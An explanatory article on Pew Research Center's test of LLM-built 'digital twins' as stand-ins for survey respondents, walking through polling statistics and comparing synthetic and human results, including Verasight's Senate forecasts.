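# Pew Research Center's test of AI "digital twins" as survey respondents

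## What Pew found, and the survey terms needed to follow it

A synthetic survey is one whose answers come from an AI model instead of from people. On 30 September 2026 Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling and research group in Washington, published a test of the method. Pew's researchers used Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to build "digital twins" of real people. They then compared the twins' answers to survey questions with the answers people had given to the same questions.

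Aaron Smith and five colleagues (2026) answered "Not Really" in the title of *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* They concluded that synthetic surveys "do a poor job of estimating the public mood" and that the results are particularly unreliable for certain groups, such as Black adults and Republicans. In a second chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Smith and colleagues reported that the simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look "nearly universal".

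Earlier studies, some of them Pew's own, had shown signs of this. Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president of methods and innovation, discussed them in May 2026 in Pew Research Center's *Q&A: Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* (2026). She said that AI estimates tended to stereotype groups and understate disagreement, and that they captured Republican viewpoints less well than Democratic ones.

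### How a few thousand answers describe a country

A synthetic survey has to meet the standard of a good poll of real people. Pew's US polls use the American Trends Panel, a standing group of roughly 10,000 randomly selected adults from across the country, as Claudia Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*. Pew recruits members by sending letters to addresses picked at random from a list of all US home addresses. Nobody can sign up or nominate a friend. Members answer online or by phone, because some groups of Americans are reluctant to take surveys on the web.

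This makes the panel a probability sample, meaning one drawn at random so that each member of the population has a known chance of selection. With random selection, people's opinions don't affect whether the pollster contacts them. A person who follows politics closely is no more likely to get a letter than a person who ignores it. Random selection also lets pollsters estimate how far the result is likely to be from the true figure for the population.

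Pew selects people to invite at random, but they decide whether to accept. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 5,119 of the 5,854 panel members approached for a February 2026 survey took part, or 87%. The response rate falls to 3% when it also accounts for the many people who declined the original invitation to join the panel and those who joined but later left.

Pollsters partly correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. In an invented example, adults under 30 make up 20% of a population but only 10% of survey respondents. Each young respondent then gets a weight of 2 (20 divided by 10) and each older respondent a weight of 0.89 (80 divided by 90). If 60% of the young and 40% of the older respondents favor some policy, the raw result is 42% and the weighted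 result is 44%. Real polls weight by several characteristics at once.

Weighting also lets a pollster deliberately recruit extra members of a small group, which is called oversampling, and then count each of them for less. Pew oversampled Hispanic adults in 2019, Black adults in 2022 and Asian adults in 2023, according to the methodology of its survey on memories of 9/11 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Weighting cannot supply opinions that nobody gave. It works to the extent that the young people who answered resemble the young people who did not. Random recruitment does not guarantee good weighting. Kennedy points to recent election polls that used probability samples but had poor weights and were "way off".

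The February survey had a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of respondents who give a certain answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half. With 5,119 respondents it then comes to 1.4 points. Pew's figure is a little larger because weighting lets some people's answers count for more than others', which adds noise. In effect, the 5,119 weighted respondents carry about as much information as 3,750 unweighted ones. Smaller groups within the sample have wider margins: for 500 people the formula gives 4.4 points, even before weighting.

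The margin of error accounts only for chance in who is sampled. It leaves out bias, an error in one direction that does not shrink as the sample grows. If supporters of one party refuse surveys more often than others and the weights do not correct for it, a sample ten times as large will be wrong by the same amount, even though its margin of error will be smaller.

### Samples of volunteers

Many cheaper online polls use opt-in samples instead of recruiting people at random. These samples consist of people who volunteered for online surveys, for example by responding to a social media ad that offered a reward. Nobody knows what chance any given adult had of being included, so the pollster has to rely much more on weighting and modeling. Opt-in polls have multiplied over the past decade. Michael Dimock (2026) writes in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that the cost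 of high-quality polling has risen fast, and that there are now fewer high-quality polls relative to opt-in ones. He grants that some opt-in pollsters have decent track records, but says their methods are often too opaque for outsiders to tell why.

Opt-in polls can be accurate on the topline, the result for all respondents together. Kennedy says they may come close to probability polls on a question like presidential approval. But they have been wrong about young adults and about rare attitudes or traits, such as support for political violence or membership of an Orthodox Christian church. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Scott Keeter, 2024) examines a notorious opt-in poll that may have misled the public about Holocaust denial among young Americans. Similarly, if AI respondents match the topline of a familiar question, that is weak evidence that they will be accurate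 about groups or on questions that pollsters seldom ask.

### From language model to digital twin

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text. Given a piece of writing, called the prompt, it produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. Claude Opus 4.6 and the models behind ChatGPT are LLMs.

An LLM's training text contains the opinions of many people, so the model can write like different kinds of people. Ambuj Tewari describes the basic method in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. A pollster writes a prompt telling the model that it is, say, a young urban college student with conservative views, and asks it to answer the survey questions. Changing the description produces a different respondent, and the model's built-in randomness produces some variety even when the description stays the same. By combining the two, a pollster can get 10,000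 responses from one model. The set of simulated respondents is called a silicon sample.

Researchers use such samples in two ways, which the online notes *synthetic respondents* distinguish. One is to imitate a group. For instance, the prompts might describe Republicans aged 30 to 45, and the goal is to reproduce the spread of their opinions on immigration, with no claim about any individual. The other is to imitate a particular person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) calls digital twins "LLM-based models of real individuals". A twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's recorded characteristics or past answers. The information about that person in the prompt is called the profile.

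An analyst who has a twin for each person can later group the twins by age, region or anything else in their profiles, but can't split a group portrait of "Republicans aged 30 to 45" into individuals. Twins are also easier to test, because each twin's answers can be compared with those of the person it is based on.

A twin survey can be judged by how many individual answers it gets right or by how close its total is to the real one, and it can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people would answer yes to a question. If the twins get 100 of the yes-sayers and 100 of the no-sayers wrong, only 80% of the individual answers are right, but the total is exactly right because the mistakes cancel. If the twins get only 100 people wrong but all of them are yes-sayers, 90% of the answers are right and the total is 10 percentage points too low. The total matters most in a poll, so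 the direction of the mistakes matters more than their number.

The term "silicon sampling" goes back to Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023), whose paper *Out of One, Many* did much to start the field. They gave GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, demographic backstories and had it predict how the people described would vote. They reported that its predictions closely matched the votes of real people. The result is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3 is several generations old. Votes are also fairly easy to predict in American elections, since a person's party largely determines their vote and a profile may already include it. Few other survey questions have such a strong predictor.

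### Why the idea finds buyers

Surveys of people are expensive, partly because fewer people respond than used to, so pollsters have to contact more of them to fill the same sample. Tewari cites one provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a 10-minute survey of 1,000 people, or tens of dollars per interview. Probability polls cost even more because they require letters, phone interviews and a long effort to persuade people who never asked to take part. Pew pays its panel members an average of $11 per survey, so the rewards alone for a survey the size of the February one come to about $56,000.

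Researchers don't have to recruit or reward an LLM, and they can ask it a new question at once. This has attracted investors. The startup Simile closed a $100 million funding round in February 2026 to help firms predict human behavior. Peng and colleagues write that scientists and practitioners are "aggressively moving" to use digital twins in social science and policy research.

A company can enlarge a silicon sample from 1,000 to 100,000 simulated respondents for little money, and the margin-of-error formula will then give 0.3 points. That figure is misleading because the formula assumes independent random draws from the population, while simulated respondents are draws from a model. If the model is biased on a question, adding respondents won't remove the bias.

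Tewari's more basic objection is that surveys are measuring instruments, and nobody would trust a thermometer that reported an AI model's guess at the patient's temperature. Tewari accepts that pollsters have long relied on statistical models to generalize from a limited number of replies. Weighting is one such model, but it adjusts answers that people have just given. A purely synthetic survey contains no new answers, so it cannot reveal a change in opinion that neither the profiles nor the training text reflects. Only testing can show how often this makes the estimate wrong, and Pew's experiment is one such test.

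### AI answers that pass for human ones

News stories often conflate synthetic surveys with another problem, people using AI to fake human answers in opt-in polls. In a synthetic survey, the researcher generates the answers and knows where they came from. In an opt-in poll with faked answers, the pollster set out to survey people, but someone cheated by using AI. Readers of a synthetic survey may not know the source of the answers, and Tewari worries about pollsters who present simulated results as if people had given them.

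People cheat on surveys for the reward money. In Kennedy's hypothetical example, someone who sets up five bot accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, could collect $30,000 a month. These bots belong to a larger group of "bogus respondents", who make no effort to answer truthfully and rush through surveys for the payment. Many give positive answers regardless of the question.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Andrew Mercer, 2026) shows how common bogus respondents are. In November 2024, Pew ran an opt-in survey of 11,114 people that included trap questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. One in ten respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% answered yes to at least one trap question. Such respondents also distort results for particular groups. The share who answered yes to a trap question was especially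 high among people who said they were under 30 or Hispanic. Mercer attributes this to insincere respondents often claiming, probably falsely, to belong to these groups.

Little of this showed visible signs of AI. Pew's reviewers classed 1% of the answers to an open-ended question as probably AI-generated, though Mercer warns that these had a distinct style and that the reviewers may have missed subtler ones. The survey is also two years old, and AI tools have improved a good deal since. Dimock, writing in October 2026, says that fake respondents, including AI-enabled bot farms, have become more sophisticated and harder to remove.

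If a company builds digital twins from the records of an opt-in panel, some will be based on bogus respondents and will imitate people who do not exist. Mercer judges that panels recruited offline by random sampling are generally immune to this kind of fraud. Kennedy admits that a member of Pew's panel could still have a chatbot fill out a questionnaire. But each member has only one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month on average, so a typical cheater could earn at most about $22 a month.

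## How the digital twins were built and questioned

Pew built its twins from members of the American Trends Panel, which suits this kind of test because the same people take repeated surveys, called waves. Pew can combine a member's answers in one wave with the age, religion or party that the member reported in another. For example, Pew invited 4,069 members to Wave 195, an ordinary survey from June 2026, and 3,488 took part, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). Only 1% of those who logged on and answered at least one question quit before the end. An analyst who made twins of these people could compare nearly every synthetic answer with a human one.

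### What the model learns about each person

The profile is a list of variables, each recording one fact about a person, such as age group or marital status. Smith and colleagues published the full list and the prompt as appendices to their report. Both matter for repeating the experiment, since the same model can answer differently when the prompt changes.

Deane explains that Pew never exposes respondents' personal identifying information to open, public AI tools, so names and addresses stay out of the prompt. Deciding what else to exclude gets harder as a profile grows, because a combination of ordinary details can identify someone. Thousands of Americans are married 58-year-old women living in Ohio, for example, but very few of them are also Lutheran veterinarians with four children.

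Even a long profile leaves out most of a person, and the model fills the gaps, which can introduce errors that are easy to miss. *Twin-2K-500*, a 2025 paper that presents a dataset for building twins, cites work on simulated experiments by Gui and Toubia (2023), who showed how hard it is to tell a model what to assume about things the prompt does not mention.

Suppose that 60% of a party's supporters own a gun, and that the profiles give party but not gun ownership. A good simulation would treat about 60 of every 100 of that party's twins as gun owners. A model that bases every answer on the typical supporter will treat nearly all of them as owners, and their answers about gun laws will be too uniform. The gap between the two parties' twins will also be larger than the gap between their real supporters.

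### One invented twin, from prompt to data

The following prompt is invented, and so are the person and the question:

> Answer the survey question as this person would. She is a 58-year-old woman who lives in a suburb in Ohio. She is white, not Hispanic, and married. She has some college education but no degree. She is Protestant and attends services a few times a year. She is an independent who leans toward the Republican Party and describes her political views as moderate. Question: Would you favor or oppose lowering the speed limit on highways in your state by 5 miles per hour? 1 = Strongly favor, 2 = Somewhat favor, 3 = Somewhat oppose, 4 = Strongly oppose, 5 = Not sure. Reply with one number only.

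A short computer program sends this text to the model, which returns "3". The program stores the number next to what the real woman answered when a pollster asked her:

| Person | Weight | Party | Her answer | Twin's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | 0.8 | Leans Republican | 2 | 3 |

She somewhat favors the lower limit and her twin somewhat opposes it, so the twin predicted her answer incorrectly. The program then moves on to the next person. With 3,000 people and 50 questions each, it would collect 150,000 synthetic answers.

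If the model replies with a paragraph of explanation or declines to answer, the researcher can ask again or record a missing answer. The researcher can also put all the questions into one prompt or send each separately. In a single prompt, the model's earlier answers become part of the text it works from, which helps keep the twin consistent but lets an early mistake affect every later answer. In separate prompts, the model doesn't see its earlier answers, so the twin may support lower speed limits in one answer and oppose all traffic rules in the next.

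The order of the answer options can also affect responses. Some people tend to choose the first option they read or the last one they hear, so pollsters often vary the order to balance out these effects. LLMs can have similar biases, which is a reason to vary the order for digital twins too.

### How the model arrives at "3"

An LLM writes in small pieces of text called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a number. At each step the model computes a score for every token that could come next and turns the scores into probabilities:

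pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T),

where zⱼ is the score of token j and the sum runs over all possible tokens. T, the temperature, is a setting that controls how strongly the model prefers the tokens with the highest scores.

If the model assigns the invented prompt's possible answers scores of 2 for "3" (somewhat oppose), 1 for "2" (somewhat favor) and 0 for "5" (not sure), and every other token has a negligible chance, then at a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The computer draws one token at random using those probabilities. The twin answered "3", the most likely draw, but about one time in four it would have given the woman's own answer, "2".

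If 100 people all have this profile and the computer draws an answer for each twin, about 67 twins will somewhat oppose the lower limit, 24 will somewhat favor it and 9 will be unsure. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores give 87%, 12% and less than 2%. If the program always takes the most likely token, all 100 twins will be opposed. The temperature setting, which has nothing to do with public opinion, is therefore one possible source of the nearly universal answers that Pew saw among its twins. Another possible source is a model that already gives one answer a probability of 95%, in which case a temperature of 1 will not restore the missing disagreement.

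Some models write out reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the text from which they predict the final number. If it begins "As a moderate who leans Republican, I would worry about government overreach", the model is already very likely to choose an option that opposes the limit.

A researcher can ask each twin the same question many times and average the answers to get a good estimate of the model's probabilities, which users of many commercial models cannot see. Polls have less need for this, because with 3,000 twins answering once each, random draws alone would rarely move the total by more than 1.8 percentage points. Ten answers from each would cut that to about 0.6 points. Neither repetition nor a larger silicon sample changes the model's bias.

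*Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Steffen Jahn and three colleagues ran one survey about plant-based meat three times, a week apart. They generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and collected three samples of people through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The study had 11,648 observations and 123 survey variables. The synthetic samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming as good at reproducing the human ones, so a buyer who reruns a synthetic survey and gets the same figures learns little about whether they are right.

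This is because the probabilities are the model's estimate of which text comes next after a given prompt, not of the share of moderate 58-year-old women in Ohio who oppose a lower speed limit. The two may agree when the training text contains plenty of writing by such women, or plenty of polls about speed limits. But people who write a lot online are not a random sample of the public, and AI companies train their models further to be helpful and polite, which survey respondents need not be.

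### What a regression would do with the same profile

Pollsters have predicted answers from people's characteristics for decades, usually with regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with other variables. The difference is that someone has fitted the regression to real answers. Suppose 1,000 people have answered the question about speed limits. A simple logistic regression for the probability p that a person favors the lower limit is

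log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × R,

where R is 1 for Republicans and 0 for everyone else. Software finds the values of a and b that make the 1,000 recorded answers as likely as possible. If it finds a = 0.4 and b = −0.9, the regression predicts that 38% of Republicans and 60% of others favor the lower limit.

Those are exactly the shares among the people who answered, because fitting a standard logistic regression with a variable for a group makes its average prediction for that group equal the group's actual share in the data. The regression can still be badly wrong about individuals, and about Republicans outside the sample if the sampled Republicans are unusual.

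An LLM that answers from a profile has not been adjusted to match how people with those characteristics answered this question. Its training data may include a great deal about Republicans and about speed limits, but it could still estimate Republican support at 20% instead of 38%, and nothing in the procedure would flag the mistake.

An LLM can attempt a question that no one has answered yet, because it needs only the wording. A regression would need some people's answers to the speed-limit question before it could predict anyone else's. But a synthetic survey on a new question is hard to check, because the buyer has no human answers to compare its results with. Pew avoided this problem by using questions it already had human answers to.

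Modeling is less controversial when an actual count will later check the prediction. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) sees nothing wrong with using a model to predict an election, since no rule says that a forecaster must talk to people and the ballots will show how good the forecast was. He contrasts this with estimating the share of likely voters who would choose a candidate today, which is a much vaguer quantity. Most of the opinions that Pew studies are similarly vague, and no official count of them will ever appear. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns call twins "predictions, not measurements of public opinion". They wrote it for Verasight, which sells surveys of people and so has an interest in the matter, but the description fits how a twin works.

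### Comparing the twins with the people

Pew set out to learn whether AI-generated data can duplicate the results of high-quality polls, as Smith and colleagues explain. The comparison is therefore mainly between totals for the public and for groups within it. To see what goes into such a comparison, give each twin the weight of the person it copies and count an answer as 1 if it favors the proposal and 0 if it does not. The gap between the synthetic and the human result is then

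Σ wᵢ(tᵢ − hᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of person i, tᵢ is the twin's answer and hᵢ is the person's own. The invented woman from Ohio favored the lower limit and her twin did not, so she contributes −0.8 to the sum on top. A man with the same weight who opposed the limit, and whose twin favored it, would cancel her out.

Wave 195 had a margin of sampling error of 1.8 points, but the twins were modeled on the same 3,488 people who answered it. Sampling error therefore could not explain a gap between the twins' answers and the respondents' answers, even if the gap were 8 points.

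Each question produces several gaps between the twins' results and people's, one for each answer option. In an invented example, 55% of people favor a proposal, 35% oppose it and 10% are unsure, while the twins' figures are 63%, 33% and 4%. The gaps are +8, −2 and −6 points. Such gaps always average zero because both sets of shares add up to 100%, so researchers summarize them with the average absolute error, which ignores the signs. Here it is (8 + 2 + 6) / 3, or about 5.3 points.

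This measure depends partly on how many answer options a question has. When a question has ten options, most of them get small shares, which leaves less room for large gaps. Its average error therefore tends to be lower than that of a yes-or-no question that the twins handled equally badly. Two studies can report different averages only because they asked different kinds of questions.

The choice of questions also affects how hard the test is. Smith and colleagues devote separate chapters to "timely and topical" questions and to how the twins express certainty and factual knowledge. Timely questions are especially hard for an LLM because its training text contains little or nothing from after its training cutoff date. Knowledge questions are hard because the model can often give the right answer but has to imitate a person who may not know it.

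### Thinner and thicker profiles

Researchers have built simulated respondents from both much less and much more information than Pew's panel could supply. The least detailed profiles contain only demographics. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers in December 2025 to submit questions, and put them to 2,000 US adults. It then had an LLM fill in the same people's attitudes from their demographic traits.

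Such profiles are cheap, and a company can make them up from census tables without knowing any real person. But many people share the same profile. Five age groups, two sexes, four racial groups, three levels of education and three party labels allow only 360 different profiles, so in a group of 2,000 people, each profile would describe five or six of them on average. The model would get the same description for each of those five or six people, so any differences between their simulated answers would have to come from randomness in how the model generates answers.

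Some researchers simulate respondents without basing them on real individuals. According to CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, Jahn and colleagues compared three ways of doing this: asking for a whole batch of respondents in one prompt, building respondents one after another, and creating a varied set of characters, then expanding it into a larger sample.

Researchers can build a richer profile from a person's past survey answers, putting some in the profile and holding others back for the test. Kinzinger (2026) did this with the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has followed households for decades. In the best case, the twins matched the held-out answers 78.8% of the time.

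That figure is hard to judge alone, because if 79% of people give the same answer to a question, a program that always picks that answer will be right 79% of the time without any information about them. Kinzinger also reported a correlation, which measures whether people who score higher than others have twins that score higher than other twins. It reached 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. So the twins captured real differences between people, though far from all of them.

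Peng and colleagues at Columbia University built twins from the answers that over 2,000 people gave to more than 500 questions. For comparison, they also used shorter summaries, demographics alone and an empty profile. The empty profile serves as a baseline because it shows how the model answers when it has no information about the person.

The best-known thick profiles come from long interviews. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to an LLM. The model then took on the role of each person to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of US attitudes. The researchers reported a normalized accuracy of 0.85.

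It would be easy to read this as 85% of answers correct, but the number is a ratio. The people took the survey themselves and took it again two weeks later, and they did not always repeat their answers. Some had changed their minds, and others had never been sure. Normalized accuracy divides the twin's score by the person's own consistency:

normalized accuracy = (share of the person's answers that the twin matches) / (share that the person repeats two weeks later).

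If a person repeats 80% of their answers when asked again and their twin matches 68% of their answers, the twin scores 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85, even though it is wrong about almost one answer in three. Dividing by consistency is a fair way to measure how well a twin predicts an individual, because no twin can be expected to predict random changes in a person's answers. The score is less informative about poll results. When people waver in both directions, their changes largely cancel in the total, but twins' mistakes may all lean the same way, and a score of 0.85 doesn't rule that out.

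The study by Park and colleagues is now dated because it used an LLM from 2024, but it set the expectations that later twins have had to meet. A year later, *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) cited Park's work as a sign of "significant promise" but called it unclear whether twins capture what is particular to a person or fall back on broad demographic trends. Park and colleagues had some evidence on this, since twins built from interviews scored higher than twins built from demographics alone. But a two-hour interview costs far more than a ten-minute survey, so a pollster who needs one for every respondent saves money only if the twins then answer many questions.

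### What helped Pew's twins and what held them back

Pew gave the method favorable conditions in several ways. It modeled the twins on real people it had recruited at random, which avoided the bogus respondents that can spoil twins built from an opt-in panel.

Old questions can also make the twins look more accurate. Pew publishes its results, so an LLM may have read the human topline of a question from before its training cutoff. A close match on such a question might come from memory, which would make it weak evidence of how the twins would do on a new question. Profiles can have a similar effect. When a profile includes a person's party, the LLM already has a strong clue to how that person would answer a question about a party leader.

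Other choices worked against the twins. Pew used Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model that nobody had fitted to the test questions. A company with its own survey data could train a model on thousands of past answers, or ask a few hundred people the new question and use their replies to correct the synthetic total. Either step would partly anchor the estimates to real answers, as a regression does. Pew's profiles were also lists of variables, without the stories and hesitations of a two-hour interview. A seller of twins could fairly object that Pew tested the basic method rather than the seller's own product.

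The objection is weaker for questions about recent events. People commission polls largely to find out what the public thinks about something new, so a test without such questions would leave out much of what a synthetic survey is supposed to replace. A vendor might still call these questions unfair, because they are hard for any model whose training text ends before the event.

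## How far the overall results missed

Smith and colleagues concluded that Pew's twins were a poor guide to overall public opinion, and Dimock repeated that conclusion two weeks later in an article for The Hill, a Washington newspaper. Bessette Pitney Text's *Why Polling Is Difficult This year* (2026) quotes Dimock as calling synthetic surveys "not reliable substitutes for public opinion".

Pew has a stake in the result because it has spent years building a panel of human respondents. Smith and colleagues write that the Center believes "speaking to the public is essential to measuring public opinion". But others with a similar panel can repeat the test using the published prompt and variable list.

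### Measuring a miss

For a question with K answer options, the average absolute error of a synthetic survey is

(1/K) × Σ |sₖ − hₖ|,

where sₖ is the share of simulated respondents who choose option k and hₖ is the share of people who do. Researchers often average again over all the questions in a survey.

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) gives a real example with three answer options. In June 2025, Verasight asked 1,500 American adults whether they would limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. Morris then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a description of each person and had it answer the same question.

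| Answer | People | Simulated respondents | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% | +31 |
| Keep the rules unchanged | 43% | 41% | −2 |
| Don't know or not sure | 29% | 0% | −29 |

The model's estimates for the three answers were off by 31, 2 and 29 points, an average absolute error of about 21 points. The model also got the leading answer wrong. People preferred to keep the rules by 15 points, while their simulated counterparts preferred to limit them by 18, so the margin was off by 33 points.

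Part of this gap comes from the missing "don't know" answers. But even excluding the unsure respondents, only 39% of people want to limit the rules, 20 points below the synthetic figure, and the synthetic data still has the wrong leading answer.

Counting how often a synthetic survey picks the wrong leading answer can be misleading, even though the leading answer usually makes the headline, because the count ignores the size of the error. If people split 51 to 49 and the twins split 49 to 51, the twins have the wrong leader but are off by only 2 points. If people split 70 to 30 and the twins split 97 to 3, the twins have the right leader but are off by 27 points. A reader of that second result would correctly learn that most people agree with a statement, but not that nearly a third of them don't. Pew's twins made some answers look nearly universal, and errors like that can be very large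 without changing which answer comes first.

### Verasight's first test

Besides the zoning question, Morris's study had two others: whether people approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, and which party they wanted to control Congress after the 2026 elections, a standard question pollsters call the generic ballot. The profiles gave only age, gender, race, education, income, state and region, ideology and party. Morris weighted the human and synthetic samples identically and varied the order of the answer options.

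Morris ran several OpenAI models and found average absolute errors from 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini did best. On presidential approval its results looked like this:

| Answer | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump | 42% | 39% |
| Disapprove | 55% | 60% |
| Don't know | 3% | 0% |

None of these gaps is more than 5 points, and the synthetic sample correctly showed that more people disapproved of Trump than approved. But political reporters usually quote net approval, the share who approve minus the share who disapprove, which was −13 among people and −21 in the synthetic sample. An 8-point drop in a president's net approval between two ordinary polls would be a big news story.

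The totals were also more accurate than the individual answers behind them. About 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump had a simulated counterpart who approved, and the error rate among those who approved was about the same. Many of these errors cancelled out in the totals, but they cancelled out less on zoning, where a person's party is a weaker clue to their answer.

The 4-point figure makes the method look slightly better than it is. Morris knew which model was best only because Verasight had already surveyed the people. A client who buys a synthetic survey to avoid surveying people has no such check, and could just as easily choose the model with the 23-point error.

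Morris wrote the report for Verasight, whose business is human surveys, but published the prompt and profile template, which makes the result easy to check. The models tested are now old. Pew provides more important support, since it used a much newer model and randomly recruited people and still found the overall results poor.

### Why a larger silicon sample does not help

A polling company that gets a wrong result from 500 interviews can pay for more interviews. This works when the error comes from chance. The usual way to separate chance from bias is to look at the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared error over many repetitions of the same poll:

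mean squared error = bias² + sampling variance.

Sampling variance measures how much the result varies between repetitions. For n independent respondents it is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the probability that a respondent gives the answer in question. It shrinks as n grows, but the bias term does not contain n.

Suppose 50% of the public favors a proposal, but a model's twins favor it with a probability of 56%. The bias is 6 percentage points, or 36 when squared. With 500 twins, the sampling variance is 0.56 × 0.44 / 500, or 4.9 squared percentage points.

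| Number of twins | Bias² | Sampling variance | Mean squared error | Square root (typical error) | 95% margin from the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 36 | 4.9 | 40.9 | 6.4 points | ±4.4 points |
| 5,000 | 36 | 0.5 | 36.5 | 6.0 points | ±1.4 points |

Using ten times as many twins reduces the typical error by less than half a point. In a later Verasight experiment, Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, and the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Even a million twins would leave the invented poll off by 6 points. A simple random sample of about 70 people who all answered honestly would have the same typical error.

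The last column of the table could badly mislead a reader. If a pollster repeated a poll many times, the range given by a 95% margin of error should contain the true figure about 95% of the time. With 500 twins and a 6-point bias, it would contain the true figure about 23% of the time. With 5,000 twins it would almost never do so, because the range is narrower but still centered on 56%. The larger poll is slightly more accurate, but its printed margin is much more misleading. That margin is even narrower than the 1.6 points of Pew's February survey, which had about as many respondents.

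A company could calculate a more realistic margin of error from its twins' results on past questions with known answers. If their typical error was 6 points, a reasonable 95% margin for a similar question would be about 12 points either way. But it is hard to know which questions are similar. With the same people and the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini's average error was around 4 points on Trump approval and about 21 on zoning.

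### How far human polls miss

Human polls also have biases that their published margins of error don't include, so a fair comparison has to account for the size of those biases. Researchers measure them by comparing poll results with benchmarks, which are figures already known from a better source, such as a large government survey.

Pew published a large test of this kind on online samples in September 2023. It used 28 benchmarks and averaged 4,990 respondents per sample, according to Enns, Goranson and colleagues, who repeated most of the test for Verasight. Probability samples came closer to the benchmarks on average than opt-in samples did. The interviews date from 2021, before AI tools could convincingly fill out a questionnaire, so the opt-in results may well be different now.

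Enns and colleagues interviewed 4,047 members of Verasight's panel and reported that their firm was the most accurate. They used 25 of the benchmarks, leaving out Covid-19 vaccination and two questions about work because the true answers had changed since 2021. They also left out any variable used for weighting, which is good practice, since weighting forces a sample to match on those variables. They began interviewing on 12 September 2023, five days after Pew published its study. The firm already knew the questions and the right answers, and a pollster in that position has many small choices to make about recruitment and weighting. This doesn't show that the result is wrong, but a test the firm could not have prepared for would be stronger evidence.

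Later evidence has been mixed for every kind of human sample. Dimock thinks trust in opt-in polling is "increasingly in question" because of fake respondents. Pew Research Center tested three ways of screening them out in 2026, and one of them, matching respondents to voter records, made the estimates worse by removing valid answers.

Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that researchers should stop assuming a survey is accurate because its sample was random. Both work for Verasight, which sells probability and opt-in surveys, and Marshall used to work at Pew. Their argument has some force, because only 3% of the people Pew originally tried to recruit end up answering a given survey, so random selection at the start protects the result much less than it would if nearly everyone took part. It is sensible to judge all surveys,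 including synthetic ones, by their record against known outcomes.

Benchmarks mostly concern facts, like whether a person has a job. No government survey can establish what share of Americans would limit zoning rules, so tests of digital twins usually treat a good human poll as the truth. If the twins are 8 points from the poll and the poll is 2 points from the real figure, the twins' true error is between 6 and 10 points. Errors in the human poll can make a synthetic survey look better or worse than it is, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 20 or 30 points.

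### Fourteen Senate races

Elections avoid this problem because officials count the votes. In November 2026 Verasight published *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, in which Morris, Leff and Enns tried to predict 14 competitive races. Verasight finalized its synthetic forecasts five weeks before Election Day, so the results could not have influenced the model.

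The researchers based the simulated voters on a table that divides the population into 21 million combinations of characteristics, rather than making twins of particular people. They adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. They drew 1,000 voter descriptions for each state and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate the probability that each voter would choose each candidate. Then they compared the forecasts, and the polling averages from the same day, with the votes counted by 5 November.

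| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error across races. It gives extra weight to big misses. If a forecast is off by 2 points in one race and 10 in another, the average absolute error is 6 points, but the root mean squared error is 7.2.

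These figures also look larger than the errors in the earlier studies because they measure error in the margin between two candidates. If a forecast has a candidate winning 52 to 48 but the candidate loses 48 to 52, each candidate's share is off by 4 points and the margin by 8. A typical error of 8.3 points on the margin therefore means an error of a little over 4 points on each candidate's share, which is close to GPT-4o-mini's error on Trump approval in 2025.

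Both methods overestimated how well Republicans would do. Some of that shared error could come from voters who made up or changed their minds in the last five weeks, which would have thrown off any forecast from late September. The synthetic forecasts leaned 1.9 points further toward Republicans, possibly because the researchers had matched their voters to the 2024 result and the model did not move them far enough from it. The totals alone can't confirm this explanation.

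The decomposition that separates bias from sampling variance can also separate the lean shared across states from the errors that varied between them. Without the average lean, the error is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, for the synthetic forecasts and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or 5.1 points, for the polling averages. So about half of the polls' advantage came from a smaller overall lean, and the rest came from predicting differences between states somewhat more accurately.

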